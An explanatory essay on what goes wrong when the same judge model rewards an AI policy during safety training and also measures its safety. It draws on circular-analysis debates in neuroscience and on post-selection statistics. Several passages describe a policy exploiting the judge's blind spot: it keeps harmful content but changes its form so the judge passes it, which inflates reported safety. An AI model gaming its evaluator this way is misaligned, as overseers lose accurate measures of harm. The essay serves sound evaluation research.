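# When the same judge trains an AI model and measures its safety

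## What it means for a judge to sit in both training and evaluation

Developers who want a language model to behave safely have to decide which of its outputs are acceptable. People can do this for a few hundred outputs, but training produces far more, so developers hand most of the work to other models. A *judge*, in the broad sense, is any automated scorer of model outputs. The AI model in training is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts.

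During training, a judge's scores steer the policy. In evaluation, its scores go into a table or safety report as a measurement of how the policy behaves. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, pointed out that the two jobs are technically the same, since in both a model reads generated text and returns a number for how good it is. He found that the research communities behind the two jobs rarely cite each other, and he urged them to share methods but not the judge itself. His reason was Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and he concluded that "one cannot be used to replace the other".

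A team with an accurate judge may still use it for both training and evaluation because it wants that accuracy in both, and a second judge costs money and may well be worse. How much damage sharing a judge does depends on what the judge gets wrong and how strongly training pushes the model to exploit those errors.

### Three kinds of judge

A *reward model* is a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number in place of the next word. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The standard formula, from Bradley and Terry's statistical work of 1952, turns the gap between two scores r into a probability:

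P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A gap of 2 in A's favor means the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would not change the prediction. A single score therefore has no meaning as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, and nobody can read an average reward of 3.1 as a share of safe outputs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which built its reward model from a 72-billion-parameter language model, treats the score as a "proxy metric" for quality.

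A *safety classifier* answers a narrower question, whether a text is harmful, and returns a label or a probability. Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025) reads a safety policy and a conversation and generates one of three labels: safe, unsafe or controversial. The last is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. The same outputs can have two different safety rates depending on how users count the controversial cases. Jev, a commercial classifier that Lee, Moon and colleagues tested as a training signal in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), returns a probability instead. For harm, this is the probability that the response meaningfully helps to injure people, property or society.

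A *prompted language model* is a general-purpose model with written grading instructions, sometimes with extra training for the task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had their judges grade responses from 0 to 9. Whole-number grades produce many ties, so for training they used the expected score, which is the sum of each possible grade times the probability the judge model gives it. If the model gives a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 40%, the score is 7.4. Other teams have the judge answer yes or no to each item on a checklist and use the average as the score. The three kinds overlap, since Qwen3Guard is itself a language model that follows instructions.

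### How a judge's scores shape a policy

A judge influences training most directly by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to measure how far each response is above or below average. It then adjusts the model being trained in small steps, making above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

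Suppose the group has eight responses, and the judge passes six (reward 1) and flags two (reward 0). The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passed response gets +0.58 and each flagged one −1.73. If one of the six passed responses is harmful, it gets the same +0.58 as the five harmless ones. Training also uses the judge very often. Lee and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step for 300 steps, so the judge scored 76,800 responses in a single run.

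Judges also filter training data. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen3Guard team generated eight responses to every prompt and dropped the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. When all rewards in a group are equal, no response scores above or below the average, so the policy learns nothing from them. But if a judge does the sorting, a prompt that draws eight harmful responses of a kind the judge misses will be labeled all safe and dropped, so the model never trains on it.

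Another route is to sample many responses, keep the one with the highest score and train the policy to imitate it. The same selection can be used after training, when a system drafts several answers and shows the user only the top one.

The last route, which is easy to overlook, is the choice of which checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy from training, to release. If developers choose by the judge's score, the judge has shaped the policy even if it never supplied a reward. This choice can have a large effect. Lee and colleagues report that checkpoints from the same run often differed more than reward designs did at a single checkpoint.

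One pipeline can combine several routes. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) used a single model to write safety-training tasks, check their quality, pick the best of 16 responses for imitation and supply the reward for GRPO. The policy also started from that model. The researchers measured the results on four benchmarks from other research groups. One of their two rewards was the model's own verdict on whether a response complied with a written statement of principles. With that reward alone, the harm score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to tool-using agents, rose from 22.6 to 26.7. With both rewards, it fell to 14.9. The rise is modest and comes from one configuration, but a team that looked only at the compliance verdict could not have noticed it.

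### Circularity

*Circularity* is the distortion that arises when someone measures a result with the same data or judge that selected it. Neuroscientists use the term "double dipping" for a closely related problem in brain imaging, where the same data are used both to select what to analyze and to analyze it. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a paper from search-engine research, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) explain the problem for language-model judges by asking readers to imagine that the top ten results of an old keyword-matching formula defined which documents are relevant. The formula would then get a perfect score on its own top ten, and nobody would take the score seriously.

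The researchers also examined a real case involving Umbrela, a language-model judge that rates how well a document answers a query. They took the entries to a public search competition, re-sorted each entry's results by Umbrela's ratings, and evaluated the re-sorted results with both human labels and Umbrela's. Re-sorting improved the results according to the human labels. But twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, while the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

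Some of that gap would probably exist without any circularity, because Umbrela and the human assessors may apply different standards. A stronger sign of circularity is that, after the re-sorting, Umbrela and the human labels disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original entries. So the judge improved the systems but became less reliable at measuring them. *Inflation* is the part of a measured improvement that is not real, and a policy can show inflation and genuine progress at once.

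Published studies differ in whether they use the same judge for both roles. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same version of GPT-4o, with the same grading template, to reward a policy on factual questions and to grade it on the factual benchmark SimpleQA. The problem is smaller there because the judge compares each answer with a known correct one, which leaves less room for error than an open question about harm, and because a Google model graded a second benchmark. The paper warns that weaker judges may accept long, wrong answers and so mislead training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) separates the roles, using small models as training judges and a larger one only for evaluation. The Qwen3Guard team also declined to evaluate its policy with Qwen3Guard, citing the risk of "metric hack", although it did use that classifier to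 plot the policy's progress during training.

### Sampling noise and judge error

Two kinds of error affect any figure a judge produces, and they need different fixes. *Sampling noise* comes from which prompts and outputs happened to be in the test. If a policy's true harm rate is 20%, a test of 1,000 responses will usually measure it to within about 2.5 percentage points, and a test of 100,000 to within about 0.25 points.

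*Judge error* is systematic. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates it from random noise and lists known forms, including a preference for longer answers and for text from the judge's own model. Using more prompts makes the score more precise but does not reduce this error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If the true share of correct answers is θ, that judge will on average report 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The two errors cancel only when the true share is 75%. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines still treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections.

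Selection can exploit either sampling noise or the judge's own mistakes. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 5%, and a flawless judge scores each on its own 500 responses. By luck alone, the best-looking checkpoint will show a rate of about 3.5%. This is circularity through sampling noise, and retesting the checkpoint on fresh prompts corrects it by bringing the measured rate back to about 5%. Fresh prompts do not help when selection has exploited the judge's own mistakes.

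### An illustration with 1,000 responses

In a hypothetical example, a policy writes 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. The judge flags 180 of the harmful responses and none of the safe ones. The 20 it misses are in its *blind spot*, the harmful outputs that a judge passes as safe. Training against this judge then continues until the judge flags nothing. What does the policy now write in place of the 180 flagged responses?

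| | Flagged | Harmful but passed | Harm by the judge's count | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 180 | 20 | 18% | 20% |
| After, if all 180 became harmless | 0 | 20 | 0% | 2% |
| After, if 140 became harmless and 40 took a form the judge passes | 0 | 60 | 0% | 6% |

If the only harmful responses left are those the judge originally missed, both the judge's figure and the true harm rate fall by 18 points. The judge's final figure is 0% when the true rate is 2%, but the improvement is real. If 40 responses instead kept their harmful content and changed only their form, the judge still shows an 18-point improvement, but the true improvement is 14 points, so 4 points are inflation. The judge's figures are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one occurred. Which case a real training run resembles has to be measured, and Lee and colleagues found that harm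 in a judge's blind spot grew under one form of reward and shrank under another.

If the trained policy is given 1,000 new prompts of the same kind and behaves as it did in training, it again produces 20 or 60 harmful responses, all of a kind that the judge passes, so the measured rate is again 0%. Zero flags in 1,000 responses give an upper limit of about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and zero in 100,000 give about 0.003%. Both limits are well below the true rate of 2% or 6%, and the larger test rules out the true rate with more confidence. People who read a random 300 of the outputs would expect to find about 6 harmful ones in the milder case and 18 in the worse one.

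Before training, the judge caught 90% of harmful responses, and a developer could have honestly reported that figure. After training, the same judge, unchanged, catches none, because the policy no longer produces the harmful responses the judge can recognize. The judge's error rate on the old policy's outputs is a poor estimate of its error rate on the new policy's outputs.

The effect also occurs without reinforcement learning. If someone just deletes the 180 flagged responses, 20 of the remaining 820 (2.4%) are harmful, but the judge will rate all 820 safe.

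### Bias in the other direction

A judge can also make a policy look worse than it is. Suppose training cuts true harm from 20% to 2%, but the policy now gives careful answers about drug doses or self-harm where it used to give vague ones. If the judge flags 60 of these harmless answers in every 1,000, the safety figure will understate the progress.

Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with judges that had no part in the reward. They used two such judges to estimate how much harm their training judge was confidently passing, then had two people label 200 responses from late in training. Of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial and the training judge had confidently passed, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful". By that standard, the outside judges had overstated the missed harm seven- to ninefold. The sample is small, and the two annotators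 often disagreed, but the share rises only to 33.3% even if either annotator's vote is enough to count a response as harmful.

When the training judge wrongly flags harmless answers, the policy can learn to avoid them, and its safety score improves. Evaluators will notice the problem only if they also count how often the policy refuses reasonable requests.

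## Circular analysis in neuroscience: simulations on noise and surveys of papers

The inflation in the example of the 1,000 responses was easy to calculate because the true harm rates were given. A team with a real policy does not know these rates. Neuroscientists who worried about circularity in the late 2000s got around the same problem by running their usual analyses on random numbers. Random numbers contain no effect, so any effect that appeared had to come from the analysis. They also counted how many published papers contained the error and argued at length about how much damage it had done. Nearly all of this work concerns circularity through sampling noise, and the remedies work best against that.

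### Voxels and regions of interest

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen level of the blood in the brain, which changes when nerve cells become more active. The scanner divides the brain into small, roughly cube-shaped blocks, or *voxels*, and takes a reading from each one every two or three seconds. One image contains between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels, according to *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009).

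There are too many readings to discuss one at a time, so researchers usually average over a group of voxels, called a *region of interest*. They can choose the group by anatomy, such as every voxel in the amygdala, or by activity, such as every voxel that responded more to faces than to houses. Choosing by activity can cause a problem because each reading is a mixture of real response and noise. A voxel may pass the test because it responds to faces, or because its noise happened to be high while faces were on the screen. If researchers then use the same readings to measure how strongly the region responds to faces, they count that noise as part of the response.

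Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) stated in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that using the same data for selection and analysis distorts the result unless the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion when no real effect exists. Their two demonstrations show how large the distortion can get.

### Decoding a task from random numbers

The first demonstration began with real scans of people looking at pictures of objects from different categories. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether they could tell which category a person was looking at, and which task the person was doing, from the pattern of activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects.

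They first used all the scanning runs to select every voxel in the area whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. For any one comparison, pure noise produces a difference that large in about one voxel in a thousand. They split the data only after this selection, using the odd-numbered runs for training and the even-numbered runs for testing. They averaged the activity pattern for every condition in each half. To decode a test pattern, they compared it with the training patterns of two conditions and gave it the label of the one it correlated with more closely. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

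The method decoded both category and task with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers then put random numbers in place of the scans, repeated every step and got equivalent results. When they chose the voxels without using the test runs, the picture changed:

| | Voxels chosen with all runs | Voxels chosen without the test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans, object category | above 90% | about 75% |
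| Real scans, task | above 90% | chance |
| Random numbers, category and task | similarly high | chance |

The researchers divided the data into odd and even runs only after using all of it to select voxels, so the test data were not independent of the selection. By chance, the noise in some voxels differed between two conditions in the same direction in both halves of the data. The selection step favored those voxels, which made the training and test patterns match. A team makes the same mistake if it picks a checkpoint by its score on a full set of prompts and then reports the score on half of them, however carefully it chooses that half.

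Before the correction, the real scans seemed to contain both category and task information, and the two findings looked equally convincing. After the correction, the category information remained, in line with an earlier study, but the task information disappeared, so that finding had been false.

The more freedom the selection has, the more a circular analysis can distort the result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, which multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight and adds up the products. With 100 voxels and 100 activity patterns, some set of weights will perfectly separate any two groups of patterns, even if the patterns are random. Sorting can have a similar effect. In another simulation, they gave 500 simulated neurons random responses to seven conditions, assigned each neuron to whichever of seven response curves it fit best, and averaged the responses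 within each group. The averages showed strong and highly significant preferences for particular conditions, although no neuron had a real preference.

### A corrected selection step

The second demonstration used simulated data with a real effect in it and applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The correction matters because a defender of the usual practice could argue that the first demonstration's threshold was too lenient. With many voxels and several comparisons, a lot of noise passes p < 0.001.

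The simulated brain had 18,000 voxels, 200 time points and four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels at the center was equally active in A and B and inactive in C and D. The researchers added noise and searched for voxels that were more active in A than in D. Because they were testing many voxels, they accepted only clusters of neighboring voxels above a certain size. They set that size so that only 5% of 1,000 simulations of noise alone produced a larger cluster anywhere in the brain. The search found the right region. They then averaged the same data over that region and tested whether the region was more active in A than in B.

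The true difference was zero, so a valid test at p < 0.05 should be significant in about 5 of 100 runs. This test was significant in 20. At p < 0.01, it was significant in 9, where 1 would be expected.

The correction is meant to stop researchers from reporting a region where none exists, and it did. It does not ensure that the region's outline is accurate. At the edges, the search included voxels with high noise during condition A and excluded voxels with low noise during A, so the region as a whole looked more responsive to A than it was. The search did not use condition B, so it did not inflate the response to B. When the researchers drew the outline from a separate set of data, the distortion disappeared.

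The bias was milder here than in the first demonstration because the voxels had to form one connected block, which limited how much noise could influence the choice. The false positive rate was still four times what it should have been, in an analysis that many reviewers would have accepted.

### How common the error was

Kriegeskorte and colleagues read every fMRI study published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis of selected data that was not independent of the selection. Another 20 described their methods too briefly to determine whether they did.

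The survey measures how common a risky practice was, not how many findings were false. The 57 papers each had at least one circular analysis, but a paper's main claim might rest on something else. The survey also doesn't show how large the distortion was in any given paper, and in many it may have been small. Finding out would take case-by-case judgment and sometimes a reanalysis or a new experiment.

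They called circularity "the error that beautifies results" and suggested that this was why it was so common. Selection pushes results toward the hypothesis behind it, which makes them cleaner and easier to publish.

### The dispute over brain and personality

Vul and colleagues came to the same problem after noticing that studies of emotion and personality were reporting correlations between brain activity and questionnaire scores that seemed too high. One study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a small visual area to angry speech.

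Two noisy measures cannot be expected to correlate that well. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. The team took 0.8 as a generous figure for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if the underlying relationship were perfect, the expected correlation would then be about 0.74, and many published values were higher.

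The papers' methods sections rarely explained how the researchers had calculated the reported correlations, so the team wrote to ask about 55 articles and got answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated each voxel's activity with the personality measure, selected the voxels with the highest correlations, and used the same data to calculate the correlation they reported for those voxels.

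The team simulated this procedure 1,000 times with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, keeping voxels that correlated positively at p < 0.01. With so few subjects, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, so the reported correlation was bound to be very high, and the scatterplots looked persuasive too. As a parody, the team also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

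Circular selection can create an apparent difference between groups as well as a single high correlation. The survey included a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain area correlated at 0.88 with men's self-reported jealousy and at −0.03 with women's, while a second area showed the reverse. The researchers had chosen the first area for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so only one of the two correlations in each area was circular. Vul and colleagues pointed out that random data could have produced the same pattern.

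The article, which had circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", drew sharp replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, accepted that correlations reported after selection are biased upward, but disputed almost everything else. They argued that a properly corrected search of the whole brain is a valid single step that finds where a reliable correlation exists, and that the value reported afterwards only describes the finding. They added that studies of typical size would rarely get a large correlation from noise alone. Using the survey's own data, they estimated the bias at about 0.12, which they called modest.

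Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) conceded in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* that 0.74 was an expected value and that a single study could exceed it by chance. They did not accept that the correlations were merely descriptive, since one of the studies had compared its circular correlation with an ordinary one and concluded that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in a trait, against 16% for a questionnaire. They also noted that the studies with correlations around 0.8 had an average of 12 subjects and at most 16, compared with an average of 18 across the whole survey.

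The figure of 0.12 is the difference between the average circular correlation and the average independent one. It probably understates the bias, because studies with independent analyses also tend to be published only when they find something, which inflates their average too. It is also a poor guide to any single study, since the inflation varies with the number of subjects, the threshold and the noise. The critics knew of just one reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, that had measured the inflation directly. In it, a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, which reduced the variation explained from 66% to 31%. One case can't establish the typical size of the bias, but it shows that the bias can be much larger than 0.12.

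### Small samples

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but thought the critics had misidentified the cause. In his main example, a researcher avoids circularity by using anatomy to define ten regions, then averages the voxels in each and correlates the averages with behavior in 20 people. The true correlation is 0.4 in every region, and the threshold is p < 0.005 to allow for ten tests. With 20 people, only a correlation of 0.6 or more can pass. Each region has a 13% chance of passing, and those that pass have an average observed correlation of 0.69.

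So a strict significance threshold and a small sample together cause the inflation. He illustrated this with two real studies. The first, with 14 people, found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84 for a personality trait, and the second, with 53 people, found −0.28 for the same relationship.

Yarkoni's mechanism is also a form of selection, since the inflation appears only when someone looks at the significant regions and ignores the others. If a researcher reports all ten regions, the average is right. Vul and colleagues made much the same point in their reply. They compared circular analysis to the "file drawer", the tendency of researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished, except that a search through thousands of voxels leaves out far more results within a single study. The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. Splitting the data removes the bias from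 choosing voxels, but not the bias from publishing only successful results. For that, researchers need larger samples and full reporting.

The critics also acknowledged that the psychologist Edward Cureton had made the same point about sixty years earlier. In 1950 he built a test by picking the questions that best predicted a random outcome, then measured how well the test predicted that outcome in the same data. The test appeared to be highly valid. He recommended that researchers read "Baloney!" in place of any validity figure calculated this way.

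### What the two sides agreed on

A year later, in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues (2010), five researchers from different sides of the argument, answered the same 14 questions and then wrote down what they could all accept. They agreed that slight distortions were common in neuroscience and severe errors less so, that a circular estimate is not a useful measure of effect size, and that nobody should draw statistical conclusions from one. None of them wanted to discourage exploring data, as long as researchers label the results as exploratory.

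Researchers still disagreed about whether a paper should ever print a circular estimate. Kriegeskorte and Vul said it should not, but Thomas Nichols, a statistician who had defended existing practice, said it could if the estimate was clearly labelled and a valid test had established the effect. He thought that circularity produced very few false positives and that the common problem was biased estimates of effect size. In his view, a study has to choose between finding where an effect is and measuring how large it is, because there is rarely enough money to do both.

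Readers of a safety report usually want to know how often the policy still does harm, and knowing only that training reduced harm would not tell them much. Both sides of the dispute came to agree that circular estimates of effect size are unreliable, and this is therefore the part of the dispute that matters most for AI judges.

### The 2009 policy

Kriegeskorte and colleagues rank their remedies, and the one they prefer most is to avoid selection altogether. In brain imaging, that means analyzing every voxel the same way and correcting for the number of tests.

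If a study does need to select, the researcher should next try to show that the result is independent of the selection. Choosing a region purely by anatomy usually meets this condition. If the researcher can show independence, all the data can be used for both selection and analysis. The burden of proof lies with the researcher, and the paper recommends asking how anyone can be sure that the selection does not bias the result, rather than how it possibly could.

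If independence cannot be shown, the researcher should split the data, using one part to select and the other to measure. The parts must not share noise. Brain images taken a few seconds apart have similar noise, so the split should fall between whole scanning runs rather than between neighboring images. Cross-validation, in which each part takes a turn as the test set, makes better use of the data, but the researcher has to repeat the selection from scratch in every round. For claims about people in general, the 2010 paper also calls for the parts to come from different subjects.

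Kriegeskorte and colleagues answer the objection that a split wastes data by saying that the first part had to be "used up" to produce a specific hypothesis to test. Vul and colleagues add that the loss is often smaller than it looks. Halving each person's scans leaves the number of people unchanged and makes each person's reading noisier by a factor of about 1.4.

Splitting the data works because the noise in one part is independent of the noise in the other. Splitting does not help with a judge's blind spot, which is the same in both parts.

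When the data cannot be split, a researcher could in principle calculate how much the selection distorted the result and subtract that amount. In 2009 nobody had worked out how to do this for brain imaging, though statisticians have since derived such corrections for some selection rules. The last resort is to report the biased result and mark it as circular. The paper proposes doing this with a visible symbol on the affected bars of a graph, and only for results that are not central to the study's conclusions.

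It also recommends running the complete analysis, including selection, on random data. If an effect appears, the analysis is faulty, but an analysis that passes may still be circular in a way the test did not reveal.

### Why orthogonal contrasts do not guarantee independence

Many researchers mistakenly believed that using orthogonal contrasts was enough to make the selection of voxels independent of the later test. A *contrast* is a weighted sum of the responses to different conditions. A + B, with weights (1, 1), measures how strongly a voxel responds overall, and A − B, with weights (1, −1), measures the difference. The two contrasts are orthogonal because multiplying their weights pair by pair and adding the products gives zero: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Researchers reasoned that selecting voxels by A + B therefore could not affect a test of A − B.

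It can, if the experiment has more data for one condition than for the other. Suppose a voxel contains only noise with variance σ², and the researcher has 150 independent readings for A and 50 for B. The average for A then has variance σ²/150 and the average for B has variance σ²/50. The covariance of the two contrasts is the difference between these variances:

Cov(A + B, A − B) = σ²/150 − σ²/50 = −σ²/75

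The correlation between A + B and A − B is then −0.5. Since B's average is noisier, a high total usually comes from positive noise in B, which also lowers A − B. If the researcher keeps the 1% of voxels with the highest A + B, their A − B will average about 1.3 standard errors below zero, even though no voxel responds to anything.

The general condition, for noise that is independent from one reading to the next, brings in the design of the experiment:

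c_selectionᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0

c_selection and c_test are the two sets of weights, and X is the table that records which condition was on at each time point. With two conditions, the formula reduces to 1/n_A − 1/n_B = 0, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of readings for conditions A and B, so it holds only when n_A and n_B are equal.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues confirmed this by generating 200,000 random time courses and keeping the top 1% by A + B. In a balanced design with independent noise, A − B showed no bias. It became biased when one condition had more repetitions than the other, which is easy to overlook, for example when the researcher sorts trials by whether the subject answered correctly. It also became biased when the noise carried over from one time point to the next, which calls for a longer version of the formula. They expected this bias to be small in many fMRI studies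 but advised checking each time.

### Whether practice improved

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2009 count with the same criteria, so there is no direct answer. The closest figures measure how often papers correct for multiple tests. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found that 95.6% of 388 fMRI articles from 2017 reported corrected statistics. But the second demonstration produced its false positives with a corrected search, so a field could correct every search and still report circular results.

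Circularity had not disappeared. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019), a guide for people who write and review papers, still lists it. Its example is a study that finds no overall change in a group of neurons and then splits them by how active they were at the start. Neurons with low initial readings seem to become more active, as one would expect if some of those readings were low by chance.

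A 2020 review of brain-imaging research on recovery from stroke, *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, reports circular use of regions of interest in ten of 86 studies. Eight defined a region in one group of people and then compared that group with another. The other two defined regions from the same data they then compared. This share is much lower than 57 in 134, but the review covers a single clinical field and uses its own criteria, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

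Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade presented existing knowledge as new discovery, because they tested a new hypothesis only against a weak alternative that left out known facts. He calls this circular analysis of knowledge, to distinguish it from the circular analysis of noise that the 2009 papers described. Such a finding can replicate perfectly on new data, since the pattern is real and only the explanation is redundant, so splitting the data would not expose the problem.

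## Statistical theory of inference after selection

Neuroscientists demonstrated circular analysis mainly by simulation. Statisticians have studied the same error more generally, so they can often calculate how large the distortion will be and how much wider a valid margin of error must be. Their theory deals with sampling noise, and its simplest case applies to any team choosing among checkpoints.

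### The winner's curse

When someone measures several candidates with some noise and picks the one with the best score, that score is on average better than the candidate's true value. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It occurred with the ten equally good checkpoints described earlier, where the highest-scoring one looked better only by luck.

Suppose a team has twenty checkpoints, and each gives unsafe answers to exactly 10% of prompts. The team tests each checkpoint on its own 1,000 prompts, using a judge that makes no mistakes. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in one score, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. The lowest of twenty such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, so the best-looking checkpoint will score near 8.2%. Its expected score on new prompts is still 10%.

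The bias depends on how many checkpoints the team compares and how many prompts it uses:

| Checkpoints compared | Expected lowest score, 1,000 prompts each | Expected lowest score, 10,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 9.2% |

Teams often test every checkpoint on the same prompts. An easy set of prompts then improves all the scores alike rather than helping one checkpoint beat the others, so picking the winner introduces less bias. The bias also shrinks when one checkpoint really is much better than the rest. If one of the twenty had a true rate of 5%, it would win almost every time, and its score would be right on average.

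### Two definitions of coverage

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The share of studies in which it does so is its *coverage*. The usual formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the researcher chose what to measure before seeing the data. In the checkpoint example, the winner's interval misses the true value of 10% whenever at least one of the twenty scores is more than 1.96 standard errors below it. This happens about 40% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁰) instead of the intended 5%.

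Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a more extreme case in *Inference conditional on selection*. They gave 100 candidates one noisy score each, picked the highest and calculated an ordinary 90% interval for it. They repeated this on 2,000 simulated datasets in each of three situations. In the first, all candidates were equally good, and in the other two, one candidate was truly better than the rest.

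| True advantage of the best candidate | Coverage of the nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85% |
| 3.5 standard errors | 77.9% |
| 7 standard errors | 88.8% |

If all 100 candidates are equally good, the ordinary interval contains the winner's true score only if none of the 100 scores is more than 1.645 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The ordinary interval is still accurate when one candidate is much better than the rest, because that candidate wins nearly every time and the choice hardly depends on the noise.

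Statisticians disagree about what a corrected interval should guarantee. Let S be the selected candidate, θ_S its true value, CI_S the interval and α the permitted error rate, such as 5%. The two main options are:

Unconditional coverage: P(θ_S is in CI_S) ≥ 1 − α

Conditional coverage: P(θ_S is in CI_S, given that S = k) ≥ 1 − α, for every candidate k

Unconditional coverage is an average over every way the selection could have turned out. Conditional coverage requires the interval to be reliable among only the cases where a particular candidate won. An interval with 95% conditional coverage for each possible winner also has 95% unconditional coverage, since an average of numbers that are all at least 95% is at least 95%.

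Another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues shows that intervals can exceed their nominal coverage overall but fall short of it when certain candidates win. One candidate was truly better than the others by 4 standard errors, and the researchers used nominal 90% intervals that a standard correction had widened. These intervals covered the truth 98.3% of the time overall, and every time the best candidate won. When a different candidate won, coverage fell to 81.1%, because a worse candidate could win only if its score was far too high.

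Neufeld and colleagues argue that conditional coverage is the better goal. With only the unconditional guarantee, people who choose the wrong candidate are "wrong twice", since they also overestimate how good it is. A developer in that position would release an inferior checkpoint and publish too favorable a figure for it. The argument suits safety reports well, because readers want to know about the released checkpoint and have little interest in the procedure's average performance. They accept that others may reasonably disagree, and that conditional coverage can be so demanding that the resulting interval is almost uninformative.

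### Simultaneous intervals

One remedy is to make the intervals for all the candidates wide enough that they are probably all correct. It then doesn't matter which candidate the team picks. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With twenty checkpoints, each interval may be wrong 0.25% of the time, so it extends 3.02 standard errors either way. For a winner with a score of 8.2%, the 95% interval becomes 5.3% to 11.1%.

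*Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to regression, where researchers often try many combinations of variables and report the one they like best. A variable's coefficient means something different in each combination, so ten variables produce 5,120 coefficients. The paper's confidence intervals cover all of them at once, so the guarantee holds however the researcher chose the combination, whether by a formal rule, by looking at graphs or by reconsidering after seeing the results. The intervals also do not require any of the candidate models to be true.

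The intervals assume normally distributed errors with constant variance and a valid estimate of that variance. They can also become very wide as the number of variables p grows, with width increasing at a rate between √(log p) and √p, depending on how the variables are related.

For a team with 20 checkpoints, the hardest requirement is to list every result it could have reported. If the team also tried three definitions of "unsafe" and five system prompts, it had 300 possible results to choose from and has to correct for all of them.

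### Conditioning on the selection

The alternative is to calculate the interval conditional on the winner having been selected. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017) state the principle in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked."

In one example, scientists measure many effects but test only those that look promising, with an estimate more than 1 standard error from zero. A standard test at the 5% level declares an effect real if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When there is no effect, an estimate passes the first filter about 32% of the time and the test 5% of the time. So the scientists declare about 16% of the nonexistent effects they test to be real. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 lowers that rate to 5%.

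The same reasoning applies to the checkpoints. Suppose the winner scored 8.2% and the runner-up 8.6%, a typical gap in this example. The winner had to score below 8.6% to win, so the statistician considers only scores below 8.6% when finding which true rates are compatible with 8.2%. Both 10% and 15% are compatible. A checkpoint with a true rate of 15% would hardly ever score below 8.6%, but if it did, its score would probably be only just below. With a standard error of 0.95 points, the 95% interval runs from about 6.5% to 16.6%. If the runner-up had scored 9.5%, the interval would have been 6.3% to 11.1%.

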